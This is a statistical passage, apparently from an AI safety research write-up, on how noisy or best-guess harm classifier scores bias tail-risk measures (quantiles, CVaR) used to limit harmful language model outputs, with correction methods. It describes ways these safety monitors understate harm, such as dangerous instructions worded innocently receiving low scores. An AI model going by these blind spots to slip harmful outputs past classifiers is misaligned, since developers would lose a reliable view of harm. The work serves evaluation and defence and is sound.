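The formula predicts a lower apparent quantile wherever the density is rising. The density can rise in the tail if most of a policy's responses are mild but a small group is severe. Suppose the severities of 98.8% of responses follow a standard normal distribution, and the other 1.2% form a cluster around severity 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The worst 1% of responses is then five sixths of the cluster, and the 0.99 quantile is 7.52, on the cluster's lower side, where the density is rising.

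Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the cluster's standard deviation to 0.71. This extends the cluster's lower side downward and lowers the apparent quantile to 7.32. If the limit is 7.4, the policy appears to comply but actually violates it. Such clusters are plausible in language models, since a policy may refuse nearly every dangerous request and comply fully with a few.

Noise that grows with severity can also lower the apparent quantile. Jochmans and Weidner's result allows the noise variance to depend on the true value, and this dependence subtracts half the slope of the variance from the shift. Suppose severity is exponential, as in the table, and the variance is 0.25 at the 99th percentile and rises by 0.1 per point of severity. The shift falls from 0.125 to 0.075, because the noisier responses above the cutoff drop below it more often. If the variance rose by more than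 0.25 per point, the apparent quantile would be too low.

### Why noise cannot lower CVaR

CVaR has no such exceptions. For any fixed η, the function (x − η)₊ is convex, since it is flat up to η and then rises in a straight line. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Among responses with the same true harm H, the scores average H, so

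E[(S − η)₊ | H] ≥ (H − η)₊

Averaging over all responses gives E[(S − η)₊] ≥ E[(H − η)₊] for every η. CVaR is the minimum over η of η + E[(X − η)₊]/(1 − τ). This expression is at least as large for scores as for true harm at every η, so its minimum is too:

CVaR(S) ≥ CVaR(H)

In the cluster example, the noise lowers the 0.99 quantile by 0.20 but raises the CVaR from 8.15 to 8.21. The quantile depends only on where the lower side of the cluster lies, whereas the CVaR also includes the responses that noise pushed higher. For standard normal severity, the CVaR rises from 2.67 to 2.98. The expansion used for the quantile also gives an approximate size for this increase:

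CVaR(S) − CVaR(H) ≈ σ²·f(q) / (2(1 − τ))

The result is 0.07 for the cluster and 0.33 for the normal distribution, close to the exact increases of 0.06 and 0.31.

The inequality gives a developer a one-sided guarantee. If the CVaR of the scores is below the limit, the true CVaR is too, apart from sampling error. However, applying the limit to the scores also rejects some policies whose true CVaR is below it.

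The proof requires the errors to average zero at every level of true harm, though the noise need not be independent of harm. An overall average of zero is not enough, because a classifier might give innocently worded but dangerous instructions a score of 1 when their true severity is 9, and slightly overstate the harm of everything else. Its errors can then average zero while the CVaR of its scores is far too low. The guarantee also fails on a scale with a maximum score if the classifier makes any errors on responses at that maximum, because it can only underestimate their harm.

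### How noise hides part of an improvement

Noise can make a tail look worse than it is and progress look smaller than it is. Suppose true severity is standard normal before training, and training halves its standard deviation while the noise's standard deviation stays at 0.5.

| | Before training | After training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true severity | 1 | 0.5 | |
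| True 0.99 quantile | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.12 | 0.71 | |
| Apparent 0.99 quantile | 2.60 | 1.64 | 0.96 |

The measured improvement is 82% of the true improvement. Noise raised the measured quantile by 0.27 before training and by 0.48 afterwards, because training narrowed the spread of true severity while the noise stayed the same. If the limit is 1.5, the trained policy's true quantile is below it but the measured quantile is above it, so the multiplier keeps rising. Even if every response had a severity of 0, the measured quantile would be 1.16, just as false alarms cause a harmless policy to be flagged.

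Noise hides only changes in the shape of the distribution. If training lowered the severity of every response by 1 point, the true and apparent quantiles would both fall by 1. A tail limit is meant to improve mainly the worst responses, but noisy scores reflect less of that improvement than of a slight reduction in severity across all responses.

Economists find the same pattern in quantile regression, which estimates how a chosen quantile of an outcome changes with some characteristic. For harm, it could estimate how much the 0.9 quantile of severity rises as prompts become more adversarial. In *Errors in the Dependent Variable of Quantile Regression Models*, Hausman, Liu and colleagues (2019) simulated 100,000 observations in which the true coefficient on a characteristic grew from one quantile to the next, then added normal noise to the outcome. The table gives the average bias over 500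 simulations.

| Quantile | True coefficient | Bias, noise variance 4 | Bias, noise variance 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | +0.156 | +0.262 |
| 0.25 | 1.284 | +0.126 | +0.214 |
| 0.5 | 1.649 | +0.027 | +0.042 |
| 0.75 | 2.117 | −0.117 | −0.200 |
| 0.9 | 2.460 | −0.215 | −0.353 |

The estimates are too high at low quantiles and too low at high ones. The true coefficient is 1.36 larger at the 0.9 quantile than at the 0.1 quantile, but with a noise variance of 16 the estimated difference is 0.74. In a linear regression for the mean, the same noise would not bias the estimate.

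Hausman and colleagues call this compression bias. For a single nonnegative characteristic, they prove that the estimated coefficient at any quantile lies strictly between the smallest and largest true coefficients. This result is weaker than the pattern in the table because it does not imply that every coefficient above the median is too small. But if the characteristic has its largest effect in the extreme tail, the estimate there must be too low. In the training example, the effect is most negative in the upper tail, so the estimate there is too high. The true effect of training is −1.16 at the 0.99 quantile and +1.16 at the 0.01 quantile, while the estimates from the scores are −0.96 and +0.96.

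Using US census data for 2000, Hausman and colleagues estimated that an extra year of education raised wages at the 98th percentile by 15 log points more than the estimate from ordinary quantile regression. The corrected estimate depends on how they modeled errors in reported wages, and the confidence intervals at such extreme quantiles are wide.

These comparisons assume that the characteristic is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. Su (2026), in *Endogenous Quantile Regression with Measurement Error in Dependent Variable*, drops this assumption. Suppose a developer wants to know how prompt length affects the severe tail, but users with harmful aims tend to write longer prompts. Su's method needs an instrument, a variable that changes prompt length and has no other connection to severity, such as a randomly assigned length limit. The first step estimates where each prompt's length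 ranks among prompts with the same limit. The second step accounts for this rank while estimating both the effect on each quantile and the noise.

In Su's simulations, the method was much less biased than earlier estimators. However, it requires the instrument to vary enough that prompts of a given length can have any rank from lowest to highest, which Su calls a strong condition. A developer comparing two policies can avoid the problem by giving both the same prompts.

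### Estimating the noise variance

Most corrections for noise need its variance σ². A developer who has trusted labels on the same scale as the scores can estimate σ² from the differences S − H on a random sample of responses. If the noise is normal, 200 labels give a standard error of about 10% of the variance. Labelling only high-scoring responses would distort the estimate, because their errors are mostly positive. In the standard normal example, the errors on responses with the same score have a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.25 across all responses.

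Another way to estimate the noise is to measure the same thing twice. Chen, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *Adjusting for bias due to measurement error in functional quantile regression models*, estimated the noise in activity monitors and diet reports from repeated measurements of the same people. Harm classifiers usually return the same score when run twice on the same text, so a developer would have to compare separately trained classifiers or score paraphrases. Half the variance of the difference between two equally noisy scores equals the noise variance σ², but only if their errors are uncorrelated. Classifiers trained on the same labels share many of their mistakes. If they shared half of the noise variance, this method would estimate σ² as 0.125 instead of 0.25, and the correction would remove only about half of the shift.

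Overestimating the noise can cause about as much error as ignoring it. In the normal example, using a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 0.5 nearly doubles the estimated shift and gives a corrected quantile of 2.09, which is 0.24 too low. The uncorrected quantile is 0.27 too high. When the noise variance is unknown, Chesher (2017), in *Understanding the Effect of Measurement Error on Quantile Regressions*, suggests repeating the calculation with different amounts of noise to see how far the conclusions change.

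### Subtracting the estimated shift

The most direct correction is to calculate the shift from the formula and subtract it. The formula uses the density of true harm, which the developer cannot observe, but the density of the noisy scores can replace it. The two densities differ by a term proportional to σ², and the formula already multiplies by σ², so the substitution changes the result only by a term of order σ⁴. Chesher proved that a similar substitution does not increase the order of the approximation error in quantile regression with a noisy explanatory variable.

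The developer first estimates the density of the scores by placing a small bell curve on each score and adding the curves. The developer then uses the height and slope of this estimate at the apparent quantile in place of f and f′. In the normal example, the scores have a variance of 1.25, so f′/f at 2.60 is −2.60/1.25, or −2.08. The estimated shift is 0.125 × 2.08 = 0.26, which gives a corrected quantile of 2.34, compared with a true value of 2.33.

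Dividing by the estimated density can be unstable in a thin tail. Jochmans and Weidner therefore propose changing the quantile level instead:

τ* = τ + (σ²/2)·f′(q)

In the example, the adjusted level is 0.99 − 0.0062 = 0.9838, and the 0.9838 quantile of the scores is 2.39. Adjusting the level removes about three quarters of the error without any division. The recommended confidence intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeats the whole calculation on random resamples of the scores.

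Their simulations tested this kind of correction on estimates of a distribution function, with 200 observations and noise as variable as the true values. At the 0.9 quantile, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly rejected the true value in 91% of trials without the correction and 5.5% with it. The simulations did not test higher quantiles. With 200 observations, an estimate of the 0.99 quantile would depend on the two or three highest scores.

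The large-sample theory behind the correction also assumes that the noise shrinks as the sample grows. This is reasonable when each observation is an average, such as a teacher's effect estimated from more and more students. A harm classifier's noise does not shrink this way, so some bias remains.

### Adding noise and extrapolating back

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, estimates the effect of the existing noise by adding more. Cook and Stefanski introduced it in 1994 for regressions with a noisy explanatory variable, and *Estimation of distribution functions in measurement error models* (2010) describes a version by Stefanski and Bay for whole distributions. To estimate a quantile, the developer adds random noise of known variance to every score, recalculates the quantile, and averages the results over many repetitions. The developer repeats this with several amounts of added noise to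 get a curve, then extends the curve back to the point where the total noise would be zero.

In the normal example, the original scores have a noise variance of 0.25 and a 0.99 quantile of 2.60. Adding the same amount of noise once more raises the quantile to 2.85, and adding it twice raises it to 3.08. A straight line through the first two points reaches 2.35 at zero noise. A quadratic curve through all three reaches 2.33, which is correct to two decimal places.

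Jochmans and Weidner's second correction, a form of jackknife, is equivalent to the straight-line version with a single amount of added noise. The next table compares these methods on three distributions, assuming unlimited scores and a known noise variance.

| 0.99 quantile | Normal | Exponential | Severe cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2.33 | 4.61 | 7.52 |
| Apparent | 2.60 | 4.73 | 7.32 |
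| Shift subtracted | 2.34 | 4.61 | 7.49 |
| Level adjusted | 2.39 | 4.61 | 7.47 |
| SIMEX, straight line | 2.35 | 4.61 | 7.47 |
| SIMEX, quadratic | 2.33 | 4.61 | 7.49 |

All four methods move the quantile in the right direction, including for the severe cluster, where the apparent value is too low. Their results differ by much less than the error they remove.

The methods do less well with larger noise. If the noise variance equals the variance of true harm, the apparent quantile in the normal example is 3.29, and quadratic SIMEX reduces it to 2.43, still above the true value of 2.33. Li, Ting and colleagues (2026) worked with noise of this size or larger in *Estimating the True Effect Size Distribution with SIMEX*. They estimated the distribution of true effects across many online experiments from one noisy estimate per experiment, and found that the usual quadratic curve extrapolated poorly.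 Estimating each quantile separately also sometimes put a higher quantile below a lower one.

They replaced the quadratic with curves that give the right answer if the true distribution belongs to a chosen family, and constrained the quantiles to stay in order. In their one published test, with normal effects and equally variable normal noise, their method did nearly as well as one that assumes a parametric model. Because the true distribution in this test was normal, the result is little evidence of how the method handles irregular tails.

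The main weakness of SIMEX is the choice of extrapolation curve. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes that the right curve is known for simple linear regression but not for most other settings. *Measurement Error in Nutritional Epidemiology* (2020) reports that straight-line extrapolation leaves a bias proportional to σ⁴ and recommends a quadratic curve.

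Noise is harder to correct for when true harm comes in separate grades. Suppose 98.5% of responses have severity 0 and 1.5% have severity 4, so the true 0.99 quantile is 4. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the apparent quantile is 3.78, and quadratic SIMEX raises it only to 3.89. The curve of quantile against noise is steepest near zero noise, where the developer has no data. The subtraction formula is not justified here either, because separate grades have no density. The misclassification matrix suits this case better.

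### Deconvolution

Deconvolution tries to remove the noise exactly instead of approximating its effect. It represents a distribution as a combination of waves, much as one can break a sound down into frequencies. The strength of each wave is given by the characteristic function, φ(u) = E[exp(iuX)], where u is the frequency. When two variables are independent, the characteristic function of their sum is the product of theirs:

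φ_S(u) = φ_H(u)·φ_e(u)

The developer divides the characteristic function of the scores by that of the noise to get the characteristic function of true harm. They then discard the highest frequencies, convert the rest back into a density, and add up the area under it from the left until the total reaches 0.99.

The division is the difficult step because it amplifies sampling error. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 multiplies a wave of frequency u by exp(−u²/8). At u = 6, where each wave is about one severity point long, only 1.1% of its strength remains, so the division multiplies any sampling error by about 90. At u = 10, where each wave is about 0.6 points long, the factor is about 270,000, so fine detail in the distribution of true harm is practically unrecoverable.

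Dattner, Reiß and Trabs (2016), in *Adaptive quantile estimation in deconvolution with unknown error distribution*, worked out how quickly the estimated quantile approaches the truth when the noise is less smooth than normal noise. Let α measure the smoothness of the true density near the quantile, and let the strength of the noise's waves fall in proportion to u^(−β). For β above ½, the error shrinks at the rate

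n^(−(α + 1)/(2α + 2β + 1))

Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak at zero, has β = 2. With α = 2, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so reducing it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times as much without noise.

A developer who does not know the distribution of the noise needs a sample of errors to estimate it. Dattner and colleagues used differences between repeated blood pressure readings of the same patients. The n in the formula is the smaller of the number of scores and the number of sampled errors. If a developer has a million scores but only 1,000 trusted labels, the rate is the one for n = 1,000.

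Normal noise is worse because its characteristic function falls faster than any inverse power of the frequency u, so the estimate improves only with the logarithm of the sample size. Jochmans and Weidner also warn that deconvolution often performs poorly in small samples.

Quantiles are also harder to estimate in the tail, where the density is usually low. The error in a quantile is roughly the error in the estimated share of responses below it, divided by the density at the quantile. For a standard normal distribution, this multiplies the error by 2.5 at the median and by 37.5 at the 99th percentile. The theory of Dattner and colleagues requires the density at the quantile to stay above a fixed positive number, so it doesn't cover a quantile in the gap between mild responses and a severe cluster.

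### Maximum likelihood with a flexible model

Hausman and colleagues choose a family of distributions for the noise, such as mixtures of three normal distributions, and estimate its parameters together with the quantiles. They represent each coefficient as a curve over the quantile levels, made of straight segments joined at 15 knots. This approximation is called a sieve because researchers can make it finer by adding knots as the sample grows.

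The density of an outcome y for someone with characteristics x is an average over all quantile levels u:

g(y | x) = ∫ f_e(y − x·β(u)) du

Here x·β(u) is the true outcome at level u, and f_e is the noise density. A search algorithm finds the coefficient curves and noise parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable.

The method needs characteristics that affect harm, but not a separate estimate of the noise variance. If scores are normally distributed with variance 1.25, harm could have variance 1 and noise 0.25, or the reverse, and the distribution alone does not show which. If harm varies more on adversarial prompts than on ordinary ones while the noise stays the same, comparing scores between the two groups shows how much of the spread is noise.

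At least one of the characteristics must be continuous, and the noise must not depend on any of them. Harm classifiers may well violate the second condition. If the noise were larger on medical prompts than on cooking prompts, the method could count the extra noise as a wider range of true severity.

In simulations with 100,000 observations, the method's average bias for two coefficients was 0.6% and 1.5% of their true values, compared with 12% and 22% for ordinary quantile regression. The method also worked when the noise did not belong to the assumed family. With Laplace noise, it had almost no bias in the first coefficient at the 0.9 quantile, while ordinary quantile regression had a bias of −0.24.

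The tables of results stop at the 0.9 quantile, and performance is probably worse at 0.99 for two reasons. First, if the 15 knots are evenly spaced, a single straight piece covers roughly the top 6% of levels, so the estimate at 0.99 depends partly on much less extreme responses. Second, if the noise is normal, the proven error bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(n), where n is the sample size. Halving the bound for a sample of 10,000 would require 100 million observations.

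### A model for the tail alone

Yue and colleagues designed a likelihood method specifically for tails. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the amount by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution. The share of these values that exceed the threshold by more than t is

(1 + ξt/s)^(−1/ξ)

where s sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. A negative ξ gives the tail a maximum, as on a bounded severity scale.

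Noise moves scores across the threshold in both directions, so modelling only those above it would be wrong. The method combines a smooth estimate of the distribution below the threshold with a generalized Pareto tail and adds normal noise to both. It then fits the tail parameters and the noise variance to the high scores and the number of scores below the threshold. This fit does not use the exact values of the low scores, so the result is less sensitive to how the method models mild responses.

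The simulations that tested the method used 2,000 earthquake magnitudes per dataset and a tail scale of 0.6. The table shows how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true quantile, with and without the correction. The quantiles are for magnitudes above the threshold, so they are further out in the tail than the same percentiles of all magnitudes.

| Noise standard deviation | 90% quantile, uncorrected | 90% quantile, corrected | 99.5% quantile, uncorrected | 99.5% quantile, corrected |
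|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 93% | 86% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 97% | 89% | 93% |
| 0.4 | 1% | 93% | 47% | 90% |

With the largest noise, the uncorrected intervals almost always missed the 90% quantile. They did better at 99.5% because ignoring the noise made the estimated scale too large and the estimated shape too low, and these errors partly cancelled far out in the tail. For some very extreme values, the uncorrected estimate was closer to the truth on average than the corrected one, because estimating the noise made the corrected estimate more variable. The correction therefore helps mainly by bringing the confidence interval's actual coverage closer to its stated level, which matters if a developer uses the interval's upper end to decide whether a policy meets a limit.

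The method had trouble detecting small noise. When the true standard deviation was 0.1, most estimates were close to zero. It also became less reliable when related characteristics affected both the noise and the tail. This could easily happen with harm scores, since a prompt's topic may affect both. Yue and colleagues stabilized the estimates with a penalty that keeps the estimated noise within a range experts consider plausible. For a harm classifier, trusted labels could supply that range.

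### Corrections at the 99th percentile

The amount of data needed depends on the correction method. For the shift formula, the slope of the score density is the hardest quantity to estimate. In the normal example, with bell curves of standard deviation 0.3, the standard error of the slope is about 7% of its value with 10,000 scores, 22% with 1,000 and 89% with 64. A pool of 64 scores, as in the RAD experiments, is far too small for the formula. A developer could still use the formula or SIMEX between training rounds, on several thousand new responses.

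Correcting for noise is worthwhile only if the noise shifts the quantile by a large amount relative to sampling error. With 10,000 scores, the apparent 0.99 quantile has a standard error of about 0.04. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 shifts the quantile by 0.27, so the correction helps, but a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts it by only 0.01, which is well within sampling error.

For moderate noise of known variance, the formula and SIMEX are the most practical choices at the 99th percentile. The tail model is better suited to larger noise, provided the tail is smooth enough for a generalized Pareto distribution to fit, which may not be true if it contains a rare cluster of severe cases. Deconvolution is a poor choice at this level if the noise is close to normal, and the method of Hausman and colleagues lacks published evidence beyond the 0.9 quantile, where its simulations stop. For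 a CVaR limit, a developer can subtract σ²·f(q)/(2(1 − τ)). This correction is easier to estimate because it requires the height of the density but not its slope.

Statisticians often shrink noisy measurements towards their mean to make each one more accurate on average, but doing this to the scores before calculating the tail would make the tail look too safe instead of too harmful. In the normal example, true harm accounts for 1/1.25 of the variance of the scores, so the best prediction of a response's true severity is 0.8 times its score. The 0.99 quantile of these predictions is 0.8 × 2.60 = 2.08, well below the true 2.33. Jochmans and Weidner also point out that the spread of shrunken estimates is too small.

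## Harm scores that are best guesses

Shrinking noisy scores towards their mean turns them into best guesses, because each new score is the average true severity of the responses that received the old one. Many classifiers already output best guesses, because the usual training losses are lowest when each score equals the average severity of the responses that receive it.

Suppose a classifier cannot tell ten responses apart, and trusted labels give nine of them severity 0 and one severity 10. The ten must share a single score. With squared error as the loss, a score of 0 costs 100 in total, a score of 10 costs 900, and a score of 1, the average, costs 90, which is the minimum. For any group of responses with the same visible features X,

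E[(H − s)² | X] = Var(H | X) + (E[H | X] − s)²

The score s affects only the last term, so the best score is E[H | X], the average true harm given the classifier's input X. The same score minimizes the expected log loss used with yes-or-no labels. If a share p of the examples with the same X is harmful, the expected loss −p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s) is smallest at s = p.

These averages vary less than the severities behind them:

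Var(H) = Var(S) + E[Var(H | X)]

The last term is the variation in severity among responses that the classifier cannot distinguish, and the scores contain none of it.

Models that predict household wealth from satellite images show the same compression, even though the best explain almost 80% of the variance. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, found that predictions for African survey sites were too high in poor places and too low in wealthy ones. Scarce data makes the compression worse. In their example, an image suggests a wealth index of 80, but the model predicts closer to 70 because its training data contains thousands of values near 70 and only one of 80. Severe harm is also rare in most training data.

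Cost models trained on comparisons are an exception, because they don't necessarily rank responses by average severity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that least-squares regression converges to the average rating, while a Bradley-Terry model orders responses by their Borda count, the average probability of winning a comparison. Suppose only one annotator in ten recognizes a danger in a response. That annotator would rate its severity 10 and the others would rate it 0.5, for an average of 1.45. All ten would rate a second response 1. Nine of the ten therefore rank the second response as more harmful, and the cost model gives it the higher score even though its average severity is lower.

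Pandit and colleagues point out that comparisons also force one of two harmless responses to score higher than the other, although the best guess for both is zero. The results below therefore apply to classifiers that predict the severity or probability of harm, but not necessarily to the cost model in Safe RLHF.

### Optimal prediction error and Berkson error

Economists encountered this kind of error in surveys. In an early version of their work, Hyslop and Imbens (2000) suggested that people who know they are unsure of a figure may report their best estimate. The published version, Hyslop and Imbens (2001), *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, treats the recorded data as optimal predictions based on some set of information. The error is then uncorrelated with the reported value and necessarily correlated with the true one, which is the opposite of how independent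 noise behaves.

In Berkson error, which the statistician Joseph Berkson discussed in 1950, the difference u = H − S is independent of the score. For example, researchers might assign every worker in a group the group's average exposure to a chemical, so that the workers' true exposures vary around the assigned value. The error of an optimal prediction only has to average zero at each score. When harm is yes-or-no, u cannot be independent of the score, because its variance is 0.25 at a predicted probability of 0.5 but about 0.01 at a predicted probability of 0.01.

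Freedman (2018), in *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology*, notes that Berkson error and independent noise have opposite effects in regressions as well as on upper percentiles. Hyslop and Imbens showed that error from optimal prediction causes no bias when it is in an explanatory variable, but biases the estimated effect towards zero when it is in the outcome. In Freedman's example, a dietary study predicted potassium density from questionnaires. Among women aged 50, the predicted median was 66 mg per 1,000 kcal higher for those with postgraduate education than for those who had finished only high school. An unbiased estimate of the difference was 220 mg per 1,000 kcal. A developer who used best-guess scores to compare harm on two kinds of prompt could understate the difference in the same way if the classifier lacked information about what made one kind more harmful.

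### Why a best guess cannot raise CVaR

The proof that independent noise cannot lower CVaR also works with S and H exchanged. If S is a best guess, then E[H | S] = S, and Jensen's inequality gives, for every η,

E[(H − η)₊ | S] ≥ (E[H | S] − η)₊ = (S − η)₊

The remaining steps are the same as before and lead to

CVaR(S) ≤ CVaR(H)

The argument works for any measure that is the minimum over η of the average of a convex function. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (2009) lists several such measures, including variance.

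If the CVaR of best-guess scores exceeds the limit, the true CVaR does too, apart from sampling error. A developer can therefore rely on a failed test, but a passed test doesn't show that the true CVaR is within the limit. The reverse is true for scores with independent noise, where only a pass is reliable.

Mathematicians have extended the result well beyond CVaR. A risk measure is "dilatation monotone" if replacing outcomes with their group averages never increases the risk. Rahsepar and Xanthos (2020), in *On the extension property of dilatation monotone risk measures*, show that this holds for any measure that depends only on the distribution, never rates a mixture of two positions as riskier than the worse one, and meets a continuity condition. (Their measures treat high values as gains, so one applies them to −H.)

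Six of the seven weightings that Chittepu and colleagues tried in RAD give measures of this type, because their weights never decrease as the quantile level rises. The seventh, a bell curve around the 0.9 quantile, decreases past its peak, so the inequality does not apply to it.

The inequality also does not cover the difference between two policies, which is what RAD constrains. Suppose a policy and its reference both have standard normal severity, with a true CVaR of 2.67 at the 0.99 level. If the scores explain 80% of the variance in the reference's responses and 60% in the policy's, the apparent CVaRs are 2.38 for the reference and 2.06 for the policy. The policy appears to have improved on the reference by 0.32, even though their true severity distributions are the same.

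### Why quantiles have no such guarantee

Suppose 3% of a policy's responses are fully harmful, the rest are harmless, and a classifier that cannot tell them apart gives every response a 3% chance of harm. The classifier is calibrated, and its mean score of 0.03 equals the true rate of harm, so it works well for a limit on average harm. But the 0.99 quantile of the scores is also 0.03, while the 0.99 quantile of true harm is 1. The same is true of CVaR at that level. The policy would therefore satisfy a cap of 0.05 on either measure if the measure were computed from the scores, even though the true value is 1.

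A best guess can also make a quantile too high. Suppose 0.6% of responses are harmful, and all of them belong to a group that makes up 2% of responses. The classifier can identify the group but not which of its members are harmful, so it gives each member a probability of 0.3 and every other response a probability of 0. The 0.99 quantile of the scores is then 0.3, while the 0.99 quantile of true harm is 0, because fewer than 1% of responses are harmful. The inequality for CVaR still holds, since the CVaR is 0.3 for the scores and 0.6 for true harm.

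The proof fails for quantiles because a quantile depends on the share of responses above a cutoff. That share is the average of a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff and is not convex. Averaging severities within a group can move the scores of a few extreme responses below the cutoff, or the scores of many mild ones above it.

### A score that explains 60% of the variance

When severity and its best-guess scores are normally distributed, the scores understate the upper quantiles of severity. Suppose severity is standard normal and the score explains 60% of its variance. The standard deviation of the scores is √0.6, or 0.775, and their 0.99 quantile is 0.775 × 2.33 = 1.80. The policy passes a limit of 2.0 on that quantile, although the 0.99 quantile of true severity is 2.33. About 0.5% of the scores exceed 2.0, compared with 2.3% of the true severities.

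If the policy became more harmful until the score quantile reached 2.0, and the score still explained 60% of the variance, the true quantile would be 2.0/0.775, or 2.58. The developer's limit of 2.0 on the score quantile would therefore allow a true quantile of up to 2.58.

| Variance explained | 0.99 quantile of scores | CVaR of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 1.69 | 1.94 |
| 60% | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 77% | 2.04 | 2.34 |
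| 90% | 2.21 | 2.53 |
| 100% | 2.33 | 2.67 |

The figures of 53% and 77% come from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who used two versions of their method to estimate how much of the variation in people's harmlessness judgments is explained by the response itself. Both estimates use the same public dataset from Anthropic. The policy meets the limit of 2.0 at one figure and fails at the other, because the dividing line is 74%. The estimates describe variation in annotators' judgments, so a classifier's accuracy on trusted severity could be higher or lower.

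### Shrinkage and noise together

Real scores can shrink towards the mean and also contain noise. *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health*, for example, put the error in measured exposure to fine particles at 43% independent noise and 57% Berkson error. A linear model covers both:

S = m + kH + e

Here k is the shrinkage factor, m a constant, and e normal noise unrelated to H. If H is normal and m makes the average score correct, the bias in an upper quantile is

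apparent quantile − true quantile = z(σ_S − σ_H)

where σ_S and σ_H are the standard deviations of the scores and of true harm, and z is the standard normal quantile, 2.33 at the 0.99 level. The apparent tail is too high if the scores spread more than the truth and too low if they spread less. The same rule holds for CVaR, with 2.67 in place of z.

With standard normal severity, the variance of the scores is k² plus the noise variance:

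| k | Noise variance | Standard deviation of scores | 0.99 quantile of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 2.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 1.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 2.71 |

The top row is independent noise, and the row with a quantile of 1.80 is the best guess from the previous example. Adding noise with a variance of 0.4 to that best guess supplies exactly the variance it lacked, which corrects the quantile but not the individual scores. Responses scored 2.33 have an average true severity of only 1.40, so a training method that penalizes the highest scores would often penalize the wrong responses.

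Earnings data show that shrinkage can outweigh substantial noise. Gottschalk and Huynh (2006), in *Are Earnings Inequality and Mobility Overstated?*, compared earnings that US men reported in a survey with their tax records. For a report equal to true earnings plus an error,

Var(reported) − Var(true) = 2 Cov(true, error) + Var(error)

Independent noise would make inequality look larger, but the survey showed less inequality than the tax records. The covariance between the errors and true earnings must therefore have been negative and more than half the size of the error variance. Gottschalk and Huynh describe earlier studies in which people with low earnings overstated them and people with high earnings understated them. At one manufacturing firm, the error variance was 30% as large as the variance of actual pay.

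Comparing spreads can mislead when the distributions have different shapes. In the earlier example of a rare severe cluster, true severity has an overall variance of about 1.75. Suppose the classifier gives the cluster the same range of scores as the mild responses and adds noise with a variance of 1 throughout. The scores then have a variance of 2, which is larger than the true variance, but their 0.99 quantile is 3.29, compared with 7.52 for true severity.

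### Why good calibration is not enough

Perfect calibration means that E[H | S] = S. This is the premise of the CVaR inequality, so it guarantees that the CVaR of the scores will never be too high and leaves open how far too low it will be. Three perfectly calibrated classifiers could score the policy with 3% harmful responses as follows:

| Classifier | Predicted probabilities | 0.99 quantile and CVaR of scores |
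|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.03 for every response | 0.03 |
| Partly informed | 0.4 for 6% of responses, about 0.006 for the rest | 0.4 |
| Perfect | 1 for 3% of responses, 0 for the rest | 1 |

All three have a calibration error of zero, but they differ in how well they separate harmful responses from harmless ones. The tail of the scores depends on that separation, so calibrating a noisy classifier can replace an overestimate of the tail with an underestimate. Existing guard models are often poorly calibrated, so they may overestimate or underestimate the tail.

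### Pooling the predictive distributions

A best guess discards information that the classifier may have. Instead of a single score, a classifier can output a predictive distribution for each response, such as a probability for every severity grade. Averaging these distributions over all responses estimates the distribution of true harm:

P(H > h) = average over responses of P(H > h | X)

The developer then reads the quantile or CVaR from the pooled distribution. The uninformative classifier gives each response a 3% probability of harm, so the pooled distribution has 3% of its weight on 1 and 97% on 0. Its 0.99 quantile is 1, which is correct. For a rate limit on yes-or-no harm, pooling means averaging the probabilities instead of counting the responses that exceed a threshold.

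In the normal example, the predictive distribution of severity for a response with score S is normal with mean S and variance 0.4. Pooling these distributions across responses adds 0.4 to the scores' variance of 0.6, which restores the total variance of 1 and the 99th percentile of 2.33. A response scored 1.5 has about a 10% chance of a severity above 2.33, so it counts as about a tenth of a response in the worst 1%, whereas it would not count at all if only its point score were used.

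The method assumes that the predicted probabilities are right on average for the policy's own responses, at every severity that affects the tail. They don't have to be informative about individual responses, as the uninformative classifier shows. But if the classifier assigns almost no probability of severe harm to dangerous instructions phrased in innocent words, the pooled tail will omit them.

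### Drawing simulated severities

Multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin developed for missing data, reaches the same result by simulation. The developer treats each response's true severity as a missing value, draws one value at random from that response's predictive distribution, and computes the tail across all responses. After repeating this perhaps 20 times, the developer averages the tails. Averaging each response's draws before computing the tail would only recreate the best guesses.

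The advantage over pooling is that the repetitions can include uncertainty about the predictive distributions themselves. Suppose the developer estimated the residual variance of 0.4 from 200 trusted labels. Its standard error is about 0.04, so each round should begin by drawing a new value for the variance. This contributes about 0.05 to the standard error of the 0.99 quantile. With M rounds, Rubin's formula for the total variance is

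average variance within rounds + (1 + 1/M) × variance between rounds

The draws must also reflect mistakes that responses share. Suppose 200 of 10,000 responses follow the same recipe, and the classifier gives the recipe a 30% chance of working. Either all 200 are harmful, which is 2% of the total, or none are. Drawing each response separately would mark about 60 as harmful in every round, a rate of 0.6%, so the policy would seem almost certain to meet a 1% limit. Drawing one result for the whole recipe would show a 30% chance of exceeding the limit.

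### Restoring the missing spread

If the classifier outputs only point scores, trusted labels can supply the spread. Freedman describes moment reconstruction, which stretches the scores around their mean until their standard deviation matches the truth:

new score = mean + w × (score − mean), with w = σ_H/σ_S

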